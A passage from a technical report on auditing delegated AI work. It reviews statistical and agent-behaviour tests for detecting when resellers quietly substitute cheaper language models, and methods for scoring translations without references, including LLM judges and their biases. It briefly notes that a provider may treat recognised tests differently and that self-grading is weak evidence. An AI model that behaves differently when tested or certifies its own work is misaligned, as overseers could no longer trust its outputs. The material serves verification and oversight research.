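When the records are missing or come from a reseller the pump company doesn't trust, the auditor can rely only on the model's behavior, meaning the text it writes and the actions it takes.

Distrust of resellers is reasonable. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested 20 relays, which are services that resell access to other companies' models. They put the same knowledge questions to the relays and the official services, choosing questions that GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 answered correctly and several cheaper models missed. They flagged a relay's model if its answers differed noticeably from the official service's. Seven of the ten relays that undercut the official prices had at least one flagged model, as did two of the ten that charged the same or more. When they retested 35 pairs of relay and model after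 11 to 18 days, seven gained or lost a flag. A flag also doesn't identify which model ran, since altered instructions or stored answers can change accuracy too.

Asking the model what it is doesn't help. In *Contagious Fingerprints*, Tian (2026) found that DeepSeek identified itself as ChatGPT in 64% of fresh conversations, and that every substitute claimed to be the model the customer had paid for when given an instruction of the kind a relay might add. Even truthful answers are too vague, since a worker that answers "Claude" could be Haiku or Fable. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that models named their family and developer but were right about details such as their size less than 5% of the time.

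### Comparing two samples

Language models normally generate text with some randomness, so an honest provider will return different text when sent the same prompt twice. The auditor therefore has to compare a collection of outputs from the suspected service with a collection from a reference, a copy known to be the claimed model. A two-sample test checks whether both collections could have come from the same distribution, meaning the same probability for every possible output.

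The false-alarm rate of such a test is how often it rejects a service that is running the advertised model, and auditors usually set it at 5%. The test's power is how often it detects a real difference. A test with low power passes nearly every service, so a pass is reassuring only if the auditor knows the test was likely to detect the substitution in question.

The reference can be hard to get. If the model's weights are public, the auditor can run it on rented hardware. For a closed model such as Fable, the reference has to be the maker's own service, so the auditor can test a reseller against Anthropic but can't independently test Anthropic. A company that buys directly can only compare today's outputs with earlier ones, which reveals a change but not whether it was getting the right model to begin with.

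### Model Equality Testing

The standard version of this test comes from Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*. It works like this:

1. Take 25 fragments of Wikipedia text, each 100 characters long, in English, German, Spanish, French and Russian. Ask the model to continue each paragraph.
2. Collect about ten continuations per fragment from the reference and ten from the suspect service, or 250 from each, with the same randomness setting and a limit of 50 tokens.
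3. Measure the similarity of two continuations of the same fragment by counting the positions at which they have the same token.
4. Combine the similarities into one number, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).
5. Work out how often a number that large would occur if both samples came from the same model.

In words, the formula in step 4 is:

MMD = average similarity within the reference sample + average similarity within the suspect sample − 2 × average similarity between the two samples

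If one model wrote all the continuations, the three averages should be about equal and the MMD close to zero. Suppose instead that two reference continuations match at 10 positions on average, two suspect continuations match at 12, and a reference and a suspect continuation match at only 8. The MMD is then 10 + 12 − 2 × 8 = 6.

Step 5 can use a permutation test. The auditor pools all 500 continuations, shuffles the labels "reference" and "suspect", and recalculates the MMD. Because the shuffled labels are random, repeating this 1,000 times shows which MMD values chance alone produces. If only 12 shuffles give a value of 6 or more, the p-value is about 1.2%, and the auditor can reject the hypothesis that the samples came from the same model.

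Gao and colleagues first tried the test on open models that they had altered by adding a watermark or by quantising the model, which means storing its weights less precisely so that it is cheaper to run. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the median power was 77.4%. Commercial services often return characters instead of tokens, which makes the comparison harder, but the test still detected every swap between models from different families. It was weaker within the Llama family, where it detected Llama 3.1 70B in place of Llama 3.1 8B 75% of the time, and an 8-bit version of the 8B model only 7% of the time. Haiku in place of Fable is also a swap within one maker's family, so an auditor shouldn't assume near-perfect detection.

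They then audited 31 commercial endpoints (each a single model from a single provider) for four Llama models in the summer of 2024. To be fair to the nine providers, they accepted either of two common levels of precision as genuine and lowered the false-alarm rate to 1%. An endpoint failed if the test rejected it in at least half of ten repetitions. Eleven of the 31 failed, including all four from Perplexity and three from Amazon Bedrock. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

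Not all of those eleven failures are necessarily cases of model substitution. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the reference as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, but in the examples that Gao and colleagues print, its continuations look like less varied output from the same model. Asked to continue a citation, it gave the same publisher and year three times, while the reference's answers varied. A lower randomness setting could produce that pattern even with the right model. The statistic also correlated only moderately with differences in accuracy on programming problems, so it is a poor guide to how much quality the customer lost.

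### One call per prompt

Sending the same prompt ten times is wasteful and doesn't resemble ordinary use. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that sends each prompt only once. The auditor sends 100 ordinary user requests to the suspect service, gets one response to each, and generates 100 responses to each with a local copy of the claimed model.

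The auditor scores each response by how predictable its tokens are to the reference model. At every token, the reference model ranks all possible next tokens, and the score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens the response used. The auditor then finds where the suspect response's score falls among the 100 reference scores. If the reference model wrote the response, every position is equally likely, so the positions should spread evenly over 100 prompts. If they bunch together, the Cramér–von Mises test, a standard check of evenness, rejects the hypothesis that the service uses the reference model.

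With 100 paid calls, the rank-based test covers 100 different prompts, while the earlier MMD test would cover ten. Zhu and colleagues gave both tests that budget and averaged their statistical power over every share of substituted traffic, from none to all. For a 4-bit version of Gemma, the average was 0.39 for the rank-based test and 0.21 for the MMD test. For Mistral, the averages were 0.59 and 0.50, and for Llama they were almost equal. Neither test could reliably detect 8-bit versions of Gemma or Mistral.

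To get this saving, the auditor has to generate 10,000 reference responses and needs the claimed model's weights to score them. The method therefore can't be used on Fable, Opus or any other closed model.

The rank-based test is also less sensitive than the MMD test to trivial formatting differences. When Zhu and colleagues tested Mistral on Hugging Face's service, the MMD test rejected it every time, while the rank-based test rejected it in 19% of trials. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each response, which shifted every character by one position. With the space restored, the MMD test's rejection rate fell to 21%. An auditor who hadn't looked at the raw text could have taken the effect of the missing space as evidence that Hugging Face had swapped the model.

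### Why subtle substitutions escape

Tests that use only a model's output text can fail completely when the substitute is a close copy. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell the outputs of four models from those of their quantised versions, using 10,000 training examples for each version. Accuracy stayed around 50%, the same as guessing. Earlier researchers using the same kind of classifier had reached about 98% accuracy in telling unrelated models apart, and about 80% for larger and smaller models in the same series.

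Detection is even harder when a service uses the substitute model for only some responses. In another of their experiments, the MMD test sometimes detected an 8-bit version of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model when that version wrote every response. When it wrote only a fifth of them, the test rejected the service about 5% of the time, no more often than it would have rejected a service that used only the advertised model.

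Benchmark scores hardly help to detect a substituted model. Llama-3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%. A substitution too subtle to show up in benchmarks may do little harm to ordinary work, but it is still a breach if the customer paid for full precision. An average over exam questions can also hide worse performance on one type of task.

Log-probabilities are a more sensitive measure. Some services return one with each token, showing the probability the model assigned to it. The same model given the same text should produce the same numbers, and even quantisation changes them. But the numbers also vary with the version of the serving software and the type of graphics processor. Cai and colleagues sent 100 requests, with randomness switched off, to several services and to their own copies of Llama-3 8B and Gemma-2 9B, and the services'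 outputs never exactly matched the local ones. The auditor therefore has to decide how much difference to allow, and a close substitute may differ by less than that. The auditor also needs the model's weights and a provider that returns log-probabilities, which Anthropic did not do in March 2025.

### Hardware attestation

The alternative is to have the provider's hardware prove what it is running. A trusted execution environment is an area of a processor that the machine's operator can't read or alter. The provider loads the model and its serving software into this area. The hardware then computes a fingerprint of both and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. The customer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one published for the genuine model. This avoids statistical error, but the customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

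Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown on an Nvidia H100 processor running Llama-3 8B. With one request at a time, the protected version produced 15% fewer tokens per second. With 64 simultaneous requests, which is closer to commercial conditions, the reduction was under 3%, though the first token took 16% longer to arrive.

Adoption is the main obstacle. The provider needs suitable hardware and has to offer the proof, and customers need a reliable source for the correct fingerprint, which is hard to arrange when the weights are secret. A reseller could also alter a response after the protected machine produces it. Wu and colleagues describe signed responses as the remedy, since the signature ties details of the response to a provider the customer trusts.

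*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a less demanding scheme that also depends on the provider's cooperation. The scheme adds a hidden statistical pattern to the short summaries that some models give of their reasoning. An auditor with the secret key can check which model the pattern belongs to. The check verifies only the summary, because a different model could have written the answer.

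Even perfect attestation wouldn't expose the downgrade in the pump manual, because the lead agent requested Haiku and the provider would prove that Haiku ran.

### Tests based on what agents do

An agent's text is a poor basis for these tests because the harness adds its own instructions to every request and much of the output is tool calls. Three newer methods use the agent's actions instead.

*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests which tool a model picks when several would do the job equally well. A request to send an email, for example, might come with separate tools for Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo. The auditor presents each of 20 such situations to the model 50 times, shuffling the order of the tools each time. The proportions in which the model picks the tools form its fingerprint. To compare two fingerprints, the auditor adds up the squared differences between them and uses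 a permutation test to decide whether the total is too large to be due to chance.

Among 36 open models, this distinguished all 630 possible pairs and never rejected a model compared with itself. It also separated nine closed OpenAI models from one another. The two text tests caught all 630 pairs as well, so AgentProv's advantage lies in false alarms. To measure these, Wang and colleagues kept five models unchanged and altered only the system prompt, as a provider might do without telling anyone. Every rejection in this table is a false accusation:

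| Text placed in the system prompt | Model Equality Testing | Rank-based test | AgentProv |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single space | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| "You are a helpful assistant." | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Customer-service instructions, about 50 tokens | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

With only fifteen trials per method, AgentProv's true rate could be well above the observed 7%, but it still clearly outperformed the text tests, whose rates were 67% and 53%. The problem is also realistic, since 44% of the 75 OpenRouter endpoints that Wang and colleagues scanned had token counts that didn't match the model's official prompt format.

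AgentProv needs many requests. It caught every pair with 1,000 requests, 66% with 100 (20 situations, five times each) and 37% with 25. It also misses partial substitution. When the genuine GPT-5.4 handled 40% of requests and GPT-5.4 mini the rest, the test accepted the mixture as genuine.

Where AgentProv looks at single choices, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, fingerprint whole coding sessions. Their method, LIDAR, gives the agent three small programming tasks in two versions each:

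- The agent fixes a bug, either with or without an instruction to run the tests before finishing.
- It fixes another bug, and in one version the first test run fails with a temporary error.
- It changes a function to match a specification, and in one version an outdated test contradicts that specification.

Models often take different steps to produce the same code. One may edit the file and stop, while another rereads it, looks for related code and runs the tests. LIDAR turns the six sessions into 272 measurements of such habits and finds the closest match among reference sessions from known models.

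With 24 candidate models, LIDAR identified the right one 91% of the time in the harness OpenCode, 96% in mini-swe-agent and 99% in OpenHands. Those figures assume the true model is among the candidates. When it might not be, LIDAR can also return "unknown". With that option, it correctly identified 71% to 76% of the models it had references for, and wrongly matched 12% to 15% of those it had no references for to a known model. So about a quarter of honest services would get an "unknown" or the wrong name. The auditor also has to collect new references for each harness. Wang and colleagues didn't test Claude Code, and their Claude models included Fable, Opus and Sonnet but not Haiku.

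*AgentTrace* (Zhao, Wu and Zhang, 2026) uses a model's mistakes to identify it. It asks the agent to copy an awkward string, such as one containing an invisible character, exactly into a tool that accepts only strictly formatted input. Models divide text into tokens differently, so they tend to make mistakes on different strings. When the tool returns an error, the agent tries again, and the sequence of repairs also varies between models. Llama-3 8B often cut the string short and failed again, while the 70B version more often fixed the formatting.

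These repairs matter because the two Llama models divide text identically. AgentTrace did no better than chance at telling them apart from the first error alone, but with the repairs it was right 93% of the time. Across six models, it identified the right one in 96% of trials with 50 strings, 93% with ten and 65% with one. It misidentified the genuine GPT-4o in 2% of trials.

All six models date from 2024, and AgentTrace always had to choose one of them. A current model may copy the strings without errors, which would leave nothing to measure. A harness that cleans up the input or stops after the first error would have the same effect.

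### How honest models fail the tests

An honest reseller can lose customers over a false alarm, so the auditor needs to know what causes one. Hidden system prompts and formatting can cause false alarms, and Tian found that conversation length can too.

In Tian's experiments, the auditor compared models' later answers in eight-turn conversations with reference answers from fresh conversations. Across all nine models tested, the MMD test wrongly rejected the genuine model in 55% to 100% of repetitions. When both sets of answers came from fresh conversations, the rate was 1% to 11%.

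Simple probes were also unreliable because the preceding conversation affected the models' answers. When asked for a random digit, Gemma-3 27B gave 3 in 94% of cases in a fresh conversation, but 7 in 77% of cases after a long one. A test based on such questions wrongly flagged Gemma in every long session, Claude Haiku 5.5 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 28%, although the models had not changed.

Conversation history can also hide a real substitution. When Sonnet wrote the first four turns and Haiku took over, Haiku imitated the style of the earlier turns. A text classifier that had detected Haiku as a substitute 87% of the time did so only 54% of the time after these hand-overs. Training the classifier on examples of such hand-overs raised this to 62%.

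Tian's remedy, LINEUP, compares replies written from the same conversation history. At each audited turn, the auditor sends the whole conversation to the official model four times, then ranks the suspect reply and the four reference replies by how closely they resemble the claimed model's writing. A reply from the claimed model is equally likely to take any of the five places. Over four turns, LINEUP wrongly rejected 5.6% of genuine sessions with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and it detected 81% of substitutions. The 16 reference calls cost about $0.45 for Sonnet.

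A single reply isn't enough to test a model's identity. If the test ranks a reply with four references, a reply from the claimed model comes last a fifth of the time by chance. To hold false alarms at 5%, the test can reject only a quarter of the replies that come last, so it can catch at most 25% of substitutes. With 19 references, this maximum rises to 100%, but the test still catches a substitute only if its reply comes last.

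The timing of the references matters too. In an earlier run, Tian collected them two to four days after the replies, and LINEUP rejected three of 24 honest Sonnet sessions. The reasoning effort also has to match, because an auditor who tests a low-effort worker against a high-effort reference may detect the difference in effort rather than a different model.

Even a 5.6% false-alarm rate can produce more false accusations than true ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 resellers substitute models. LINEUP would flag about 40 of them, along with 53 of the 950 honest ones. Repeating the test removes false alarms due to chance, but an honest reseller that failed because of an unusual system prompt will fail again. The auditor should therefore ask about the reseller's settings and try a different kind of test before making an accusation. *KBF* (2026) uses factual questions at the edge of a model's knowledge.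 When Tian tried a reduced version of this method on long conversations, it flagged 3% of honest sessions and 97% of substitutes.

A pass isn't proof of honesty either, since a provider that recognises a test may treat it differently from ordinary requests.

### What transfers to a worker

Nearly all these methods assume the auditor can choose what requests to send the model. But in a finished job, the lead agent has already written the requests, and the worker has answered each one once.

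| Method | What it needs | Use on a worker's finished output |
|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Several outputs for each prompt | None, since the worker answered once |
| Rank-based test | One output per prompt and the claimed model's weights | Possible for open models if the briefs survive |
| LINEUP | The exact context and fresh answers from the claimed model | Possible soon after the job |
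| AgentProv | Hundreds of chosen requests | None |
| LIDAR | Six set programming tasks | None |
| AgentTrace | About ten set tool calls | None |

The pump company can still test a new worker. It would start one through the reseller and another through Anthropic's own service, both with Fable pinned as the model, and send them the same test requests. Both workers should run in the same harness, so that they get the same system prompt and project files. The comparison would show whether the reseller serves Fable when asked for it, but not which model the lead chose last week, because the lead chooses again each time it delegates.

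Testing the agent as a whole won't detect the worker model either. Haiku translated 200 of the 1,000 segments, so Fable wrote 80% of the manual. AgentProv accepted mixtures as genuine even when the genuine model handled only half the requests. LIDAR assumes one model per session, and Wang and colleagues leave to future work any agent that sends different steps to different models.

LINEUP comes closest to what the auditor needs, because it works on ordinary outputs and with closed models. If the worker translated each segment in a separate call and the company still has the briefs, it could send some of them to Fable again. At 6 cents a call, getting four reference translations for each of four segments would cost about a dollar. Doing the same for all 200 segments would cost $48, four-fifths of the price of having Fable translate the whole manual.

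Four segments would almost certainly be too few. Tian's classifiers used full chat replies, and a sentence from a manual contains far less evidence of which model wrote it. The company would also need a classifier that can recognise Fable's technical German. A poor classifier would miss most substitutions, though it wouldn't cause extra false alarms, because the ranking protects against those. Tian found detection rates of 81% to 93% in a small trial with an agent-style system prompt, but the tools never ran. If the lead has edited the worker's sentences, the text is partly Fable's anyway.

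For many segments, no amount of testing would show which model wrote the translation. Fable and Haiku may well translate the table cell "Close" with the same German word, for example. A German-speaking engineer who knows that the cell refers to a valve could still tell at once whether the word is right.

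## Judging a subtask without a correct answer: methods from translation

The pump company may have no German-speaking engineer, or none with time to read 1,000 segments. Most translation buyers have the same problem. They order text in bulk, often can't read the result, and have no correct version to compare it with, because they wouldn't pay for a translation if they already had a good one. Even with a correct version, comparison wouldn't be enough to judge every sentence, since most sentences have several good translations.

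Machine translation researchers have worked for more than fifteen years on quality estimation, scoring an output without a correct answer to compare it with. Early systems predicted editing effort, the share of words an editor would change. Researchers trained them on machine translations that professionals had corrected. A translation agency could use the prediction to decide which texts to send to an editor.

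Effort is a poor measure of harm, though. An editor can replace the German for "near" with the German for "shut" in seconds, but may need minutes to smooth out an awkward but harmless paragraph. Later scorers learned from people's quality ratings instead. The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) tests such scorers against new human ratings.

### Counting errors by hand

Many of those ratings follow a scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). An annotator compares the translation with the source text and marks each error's exact position, or span, its category, such as mistranslation, omission or grammar, and its severity. The score is calculated from these errors by simple arithmetic. A minor error generally carries a penalty of 1 point and a major error 5, according to *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and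 colleagues, 2025).

Suppose an annotator finds 4 minor errors and 1 major error per 1,000 words in the part of the pump manual that Fable translated, and 7 minor and 3 major errors per 1,000 words in Haiku's part:

Fable: 4 × 1 + 1 × 5 = 9 points

Haiku: 7 × 1 + 3 × 5 = 22 points

If all segments are about the same length, the whole manual loses 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 22 = 11.6 points per 1,000 words. A buyer who saw only that figure would think the manual was slightly worse than Fable's usual work, even though a fifth of it has three times as many major errors. The list of errors is also more useful than the total, because 22 misplaced commas would lose as many points as Haiku's errors but wouldn't put a pump at risk.

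MQM is slow and expensive. For most languages in 2025, WMT used a lighter scheme in which annotators mark each error and its severity, but not its category, then rate the whole segment from 0 ("broken") to 100 ("perfect").

### Three kinds of automatic scorer

CometKiwi scores a translation using only the source text and the translation itself. A language model converts the two texts into a list of numbers that represents their meaning, and a final layer turns that list into one score. Its developers trained it on several years of human ratings. The standard version has half a billion parameters, so it takes little compute to run, but it outputs no explanation with the score.

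xCOMET produces a score and also marks the spans it classes as errors, each with a severity. It works with or without a reference, which in this field means a human translation for comparison. Its largest version has 10.7 billion parameters.

GEMBA-MQM prompts a general-purpose language model, with no special training, to list a translation's errors with their categories and severities, as an MQM annotator would. A newer version scores each segment ten times and combines the results to reduce random variation, according to *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026).

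Lavie and colleagues illustrate how the outputs of scorers and span markers differ with the Italian sentence "Non parliamo italiano" ("We don't speak Italian"), mistranslated as "I don't speak Spanish!" A scorer like CometKiwi might give this translation 25%. A span marker should flag "I" and "Spanish", so an editor can see what to fix.

Kim and colleagues argue against using a single prompt to look for every kind of error, because different errors need different evidence. Their system, FACET, prompts the same model three times. The accuracy prompt includes the source and the translation. The fluency prompt includes only the translated segment, so that the model doesn't confuse grammar with meaning. The consistency prompt includes the whole translated document, which the model checks for names and terms that change.

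The consistency check suits delegated work particularly well. Two models translating different parts of a manual may choose different German terms for the same valve, and neither part would look wrong alone. The check changed about 10% of segment scores but found fewer errors than Kim and colleagues had hoped, because the model they used, GPT-4.1 mini, did not track terms reliably in long documents.

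### How well the scores match human ratings

WMT compares scorers with people in two ways. The system-level test measures how closely a scorer's ranking of whole translation systems matches people's ranking, and the segment-level test does the same for translations of a single passage. Higher is better in every column below, but only figures in the same column are comparable because the measures, languages and texts differ. The 2025 figures come from Lavie and colleagues. The 2026 figures are official results reproduced in the Tencent Hunyuan Team's *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on a family of translation models.

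| Scorer | Systems, 2025 | Segments, 2025 | Systems, 2026 | Segments, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi | 0.526 | 0.484 | 0.724 | 0.426 |
| xCOMET, largest version, with a reference | – | – | 0.822 | 0.540 |
| GEMBA, 2025 version | 0.811 | 0.533 | – | – |
| chrF, which counts letter sequences shared with a reference | 0.789 | 0.554 | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| General model as judge (GPT-4.1 in 2025, Gemini 3.6 Flash in 2026) | 0.849 | 0.489 | 0.924 | 0.736 |

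CometKiwi did badly in the 2025 competition. At ranking translation systems, it scored almost the same as a control that the organisers gave only the source text, which scored 0.509. Another control, given only the translation, scored 0.572. The test was unusually hard, with long passages chosen for their difficulty and several languages new to the competition, but an auditor should still hesitate to rely on CometKiwi alone.

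General language models now look like the better choice. In 2025, GPT-4.1 came first at ranking translation systems but did worse than chrF on individual segments. By 2026, the leading model was ahead on both, without seeing a reference translation. Part of the change may come from the new segment measure, which accounts for how much better one translation is than another.

Averages are safer than single scores because random errors tend to cancel out over many segments. When the Tencent team's judging system compared pairs of translations of the same text, it picked the one that experts rated higher only 59.9% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing. Even if scores were too unreliable to find Haiku's bad segments, an average over all 200 of its segments could show that it did worse than Fable.

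The company also wants to know which segments it can publish unchecked. WMT (2026) added a task for this, in which a scorer labels each segment as error-free or not. WMT chose to evaluate the labels with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect labels and about 0 for labels no better than chance. Accuracy would be misleading here because, if 900 of the manual's 1,000 segments are fine, a scorer that passes everything is 90% accurate and finds no errors.

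### A translation cascade

Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Translate Smart, not Hard*, used quality estimation to decide when a cheap translation needs replacing. Their cascade works on a whole batch of text:

1. Tower-v2 7B, a translation model with 7 billion parameters, translates everything.
2. CometKiwi scores each translation.
3. The cascade ranks the translations by score and sends the lowest-scoring share to Tower-v2 70B, a model ten times the size.

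The operator sets the share of translations to escalate rather than a minimum score, which fixes the cost in advance and avoids having to choose a threshold. But because the cascade escalates the same share of every batch, it wastes money on good batches and lets bad translations through in poor ones.

The large model was better on average, but it beat the small one on only 43% of individual passages, so many passages could safely be left to the small model. On a test set covering 11 language pairs, the cascade matched the large model's quality after escalating 50% to 60% of passages. Farinhas and colleagues used a different automatic scorer, MetricX, for that comparison because the cascade had used CometKiwi to make its choices.

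People also rated 500 passages in Spanish and Japanese. By those ratings, the cascade was statistically indistinguishable from the large model once it escalated 30% to 50% of passages, though a test on 500 passages can miss a small difference. The cascade was also significantly better than the small model alone.

By their formula, escalating half takes about 61% of the computation of using the large model throughout, and escalating 30% takes about 41%.

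Simpler rules for choosing which passages to escalate, based on length or on the probability the small model gave its own translation, did about as well as choosing at random. CometKiwi was useful in the cascade despite its poor results at WMT, perhaps because it only had to find one model's weaker translations.

If the same shares held for the pump manual, the company would send 60 to 100 of Haiku's 200 segments to Fable, which would cost $3.60 to $6.00 instead of $12 for all 200. But Farinhas and colleagues warn that a cascade saves little when the cheap model is much worse than the expensive one, because most translations then need escalating. They still found a benefit when the cheap translator had only 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, but nobody has published the equivalent test for Haiku and Fable on technical German.

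### Errors that scorers miss

Automatic scorers are bad at locating errors. In 2025, WMT had a second person annotate most of the translations, which provides a fair human baseline for the scorers. On a scale where 100 means complete agreement with the first annotator, the second annotator averaged 47.5 and the best automatic system averaged 13.5.

That year's only test of translation into German used Czech source texts. The largest xCOMET model marked about 5% of the text that the first annotator had marked as wrong, while the second annotator marked 41% of it. Only a quarter of what xCOMET marked was right. xCOMET also used a reference translation, which the pump company wouldn't have.

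Quality scorers can miss even disastrous errors. Some systems asked to translate English into Serbian in Cyrillic script produced Latin script instead, and annotators rated the results as almost worthless. Lavie and colleagues measured how well each scorer could pick out translations rated below 10 out of 100, using the threshold most favorable to that scorer. The second human annotator scored 86%, GPT-4.1 74%, CometKiwi 55% and the new version of GEMBA only 29%. A few lines of code that check the alphabet would have caught the wrong script. The pump company could likewise use simple code to check that numbers, units and part codes survived translation, and use the quality scorer only for errors that need judgement.

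Trained scorers are also less reliable on subjects and languages that were rare in their training data. Lavie and colleagues note that these scorers tend to give lower scores to translations into less common languages, regardless of quality. *XQ-MEval* (2026) tested nine metrics on translations of controlled quality and found that their scores weren't comparable across languages. If a company ordered German and Thai translations of a manual, it couldn't conclude from a lower Thai score that the Thai translation was worse.

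Scorers may also reward translations that stay too close to the source. Research cited in *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026) found that quality-estimation metrics give higher scores to literal translations of idioms. FACET showed a similar pattern in the two language pairs with both kinds of human translation, ranking human corrections of machine output first and human translations from scratch fifteenth. Kim and colleagues suggest that corrected text may be more polished, or that the judge penalises the freer choices people make when translating from scratch.

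For the pump manual, missing context matters most. CometKiwi would get only the source "Close" and the German "Nah" ("near"), which looks like a correct translation. A scorer that gets only what the worker got tends to miss errors the worker made for lack of information. So the auditor should give the scorer the whole control table and any company instructions about valve terms, even if the worker had neither.

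### Why the score that selects shouldn't also evaluate

If the company uses CometKiwi to decide which of Haiku's segments to keep, and then reports the finished manual's average CometKiwi score, that average will overstate the manual's quality. Each score reflects both quality and error, so keeping the high-scoring segments favors those whose scores were too high by chance. For example, a wrong "Close" that CometKiwi overrated stays in the manual and raises the average.

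Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, call this metric interference. They had a model translate each English passage into Chinese 20 times, and used a metric to choose the version most similar to the others. When the metric was COMET, a relative of CometKiwi that also uses a reference, the average COMET score rose from 87.2 to 88.4. A gain that large normally means that people prefer the new system more than 90% of the time. But chrF fell from 43.2 to 39.8, and BLEU, which counts shared words and phrases, fell from 44.5 to 40.2.

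Choosing among several versions can produce translations that people prefer, so the drop in chrF and BLEU doesn't prove that quality fell. But the COMET score no longer measures how much quality improved. Pombal and colleagues found the same distortion when they compared COMET with human ratings on another test set.

The usual remedy is to evaluate translations with a different metric from the one used to select them, but this only helps if the two metrics make different mistakes. Selecting with COMET also raised CometKiwi scores, and selecting with BLEURT, another learned metric, distorted COMET scores. Many of these metrics were trained on similar ratings and have similar designs. Language model judges had the same problem. Selecting with the judge Prometheus 2 raised its own average rating from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET and chrF scores fell.

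Pombal and colleagues propose a correction that uses several other metrics to predict the score the selecting metric would have given without interference. The correction ranked translations more accurately than existing metrics for most of the language pairs they tested.

The organisers of the WMT25 translation competition took a simpler precaution and based the official ranking on human ratings. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned that their automatic ranking might favor systems that had used quality estimation to choose their output. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) describes an experiment that used CometKiwi only to select translations, then evaluated them with five other metrics and, for Japanese, with human ratings. The human ratings are probably the most valuable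 part of that design, since some of the other metrics are closely related to CometKiwi.

The pump company needs to find out whether anything filtered the segments before they reached the auditor. If the harness or the lead agent used a scorer to accept or reject Haiku's work, the auditor needs a different scorer, preferably backed by a German speaker's ratings of a sample.

### Code, summaries and research

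The trained scorers don't transfer to other kinds of work. As Farinhas and colleagues point out, they depend on large collections of human ratings that few other fields have. MQM's method of recording errors transfers much better, because it needs only a list of error types, agreed severities and someone to apply them:

| Work | A major error | A minor error | What the checker needs besides the output |
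|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | The wrong word for a valve position | Awkward word order | The source, with its surrounding table |
| Code | A function that deletes the wrong records | A confusing variable name | The specification and test results |
| Summary | A missing condition that reverses the conclusion | A repeated point | The full original document |
| Research | A claim that its cited source contradicts | A wrong page number | The cited sources |

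An error's severity should reflect how much it harms the operator. If an operator decides that one deleted customer record outweighs any number of badly named variables, a weight of 5 is too low, and an error like that should fail the subtask.

A judgement is easy to check when the judge marks the exact sentence or line of code it applies to. An operator can look up a sentence in a summary that the judge marked as unsupported, but can only accept or reject a score of 6 out of 10. An omission leaves nothing in the output to mark, so FACET records it on the source text instead. A checker can do the same for a summary by marking the passage in the original that should have been included.

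FACET's division of evidence is also worth copying. For example, a code reviewer checking whether a program meets its specification needs the specification, while one checking whether two modules use the same date format needs both modules.

The checker should be separate from the system that produced or accepted the work. In WMT's 2025 results, one translation model graded translations using its own probabilities. It had also entered the translation competition, so some of the output it graded was its own. It scored 0.466 on ranking systems, lower than the control that had no access to the translations. One entry can't show that self-grading always fails, but it is some evidence against letting an agent certify its own manual.

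### How far to trust an LLM judge

Few tasks outside translation have a trained scorer, so operators usually use an LLM judge, a language model asked to score or compare outputs. An LLM judge can apply an MQM-style list of errors to almost any text, but its judgments may not agree with people's. Translation has some of the best evidence on how well they agree, because people have rated so many translations.

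*Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that, on some evaluation tasks, models agreed with people as much as people agreed with one another. But agreement was low among both models and people, and it varied with the language, subject and rating scheme. A model that matches human annotators may therefore still be an unreliable judge of quality.

The Tencent team compared its judging system, TransRubric, with ten professional annotators on 651 translations between Chinese and English. TransRubric ranked fourth of the eleven raters, with a pairwise accuracy of 59.9%, while the annotators averaged 54.7%. The comparison may favor the annotators, because experts produced the reference scores by revising the annotators' scores.

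The team also reports that when TransRubric scored the same translation ten times, its scores typically varied by 3.3 points, compared with 15.6 points across the ten annotators. This isn't a fair comparison of stability, because the first figure comes from one system repeating itself and the second from ten different people. Stable scores can also be wrong, since a judge can repeat the same mistake every time.

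Judges also tend to give higher scores to output from their own model family, according to research that Pombal and colleagues cite. Results in *Hy-MT3* are consistent with this. The Tencent team scored translations with two sets of judges. One set was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and a Qwen model, and the other was GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI. These are the average scores for four of the models that reasoned before translating:

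| Translator | DeepSeek and Qwen as judges | GPT-OSS as judge |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.1 | 82.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.1 | 83.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.8 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 91.5 | 82.6 |

DeepSeek ranked first of all the models tested when it was one of the judges, but behind Opus, Sol and one other model when GPT-OSS was the judge, so an operator who saw only the first ranking would have picked a different winner. Favoritism isn't the only possible explanation, because the two sets of judges also used different prompts, and GPT-OSS didn't put OpenAI's own model first.

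Fable and Haiku are both Claude models, so the pump company should use a judge from another developer. A Claude judge might favor both models about equally, which would have little effect on a comparison between them but could make the whole manual look more publishable than it is. If Fable were the judge, it might also favor its own 800 segments over Haiku's 200.

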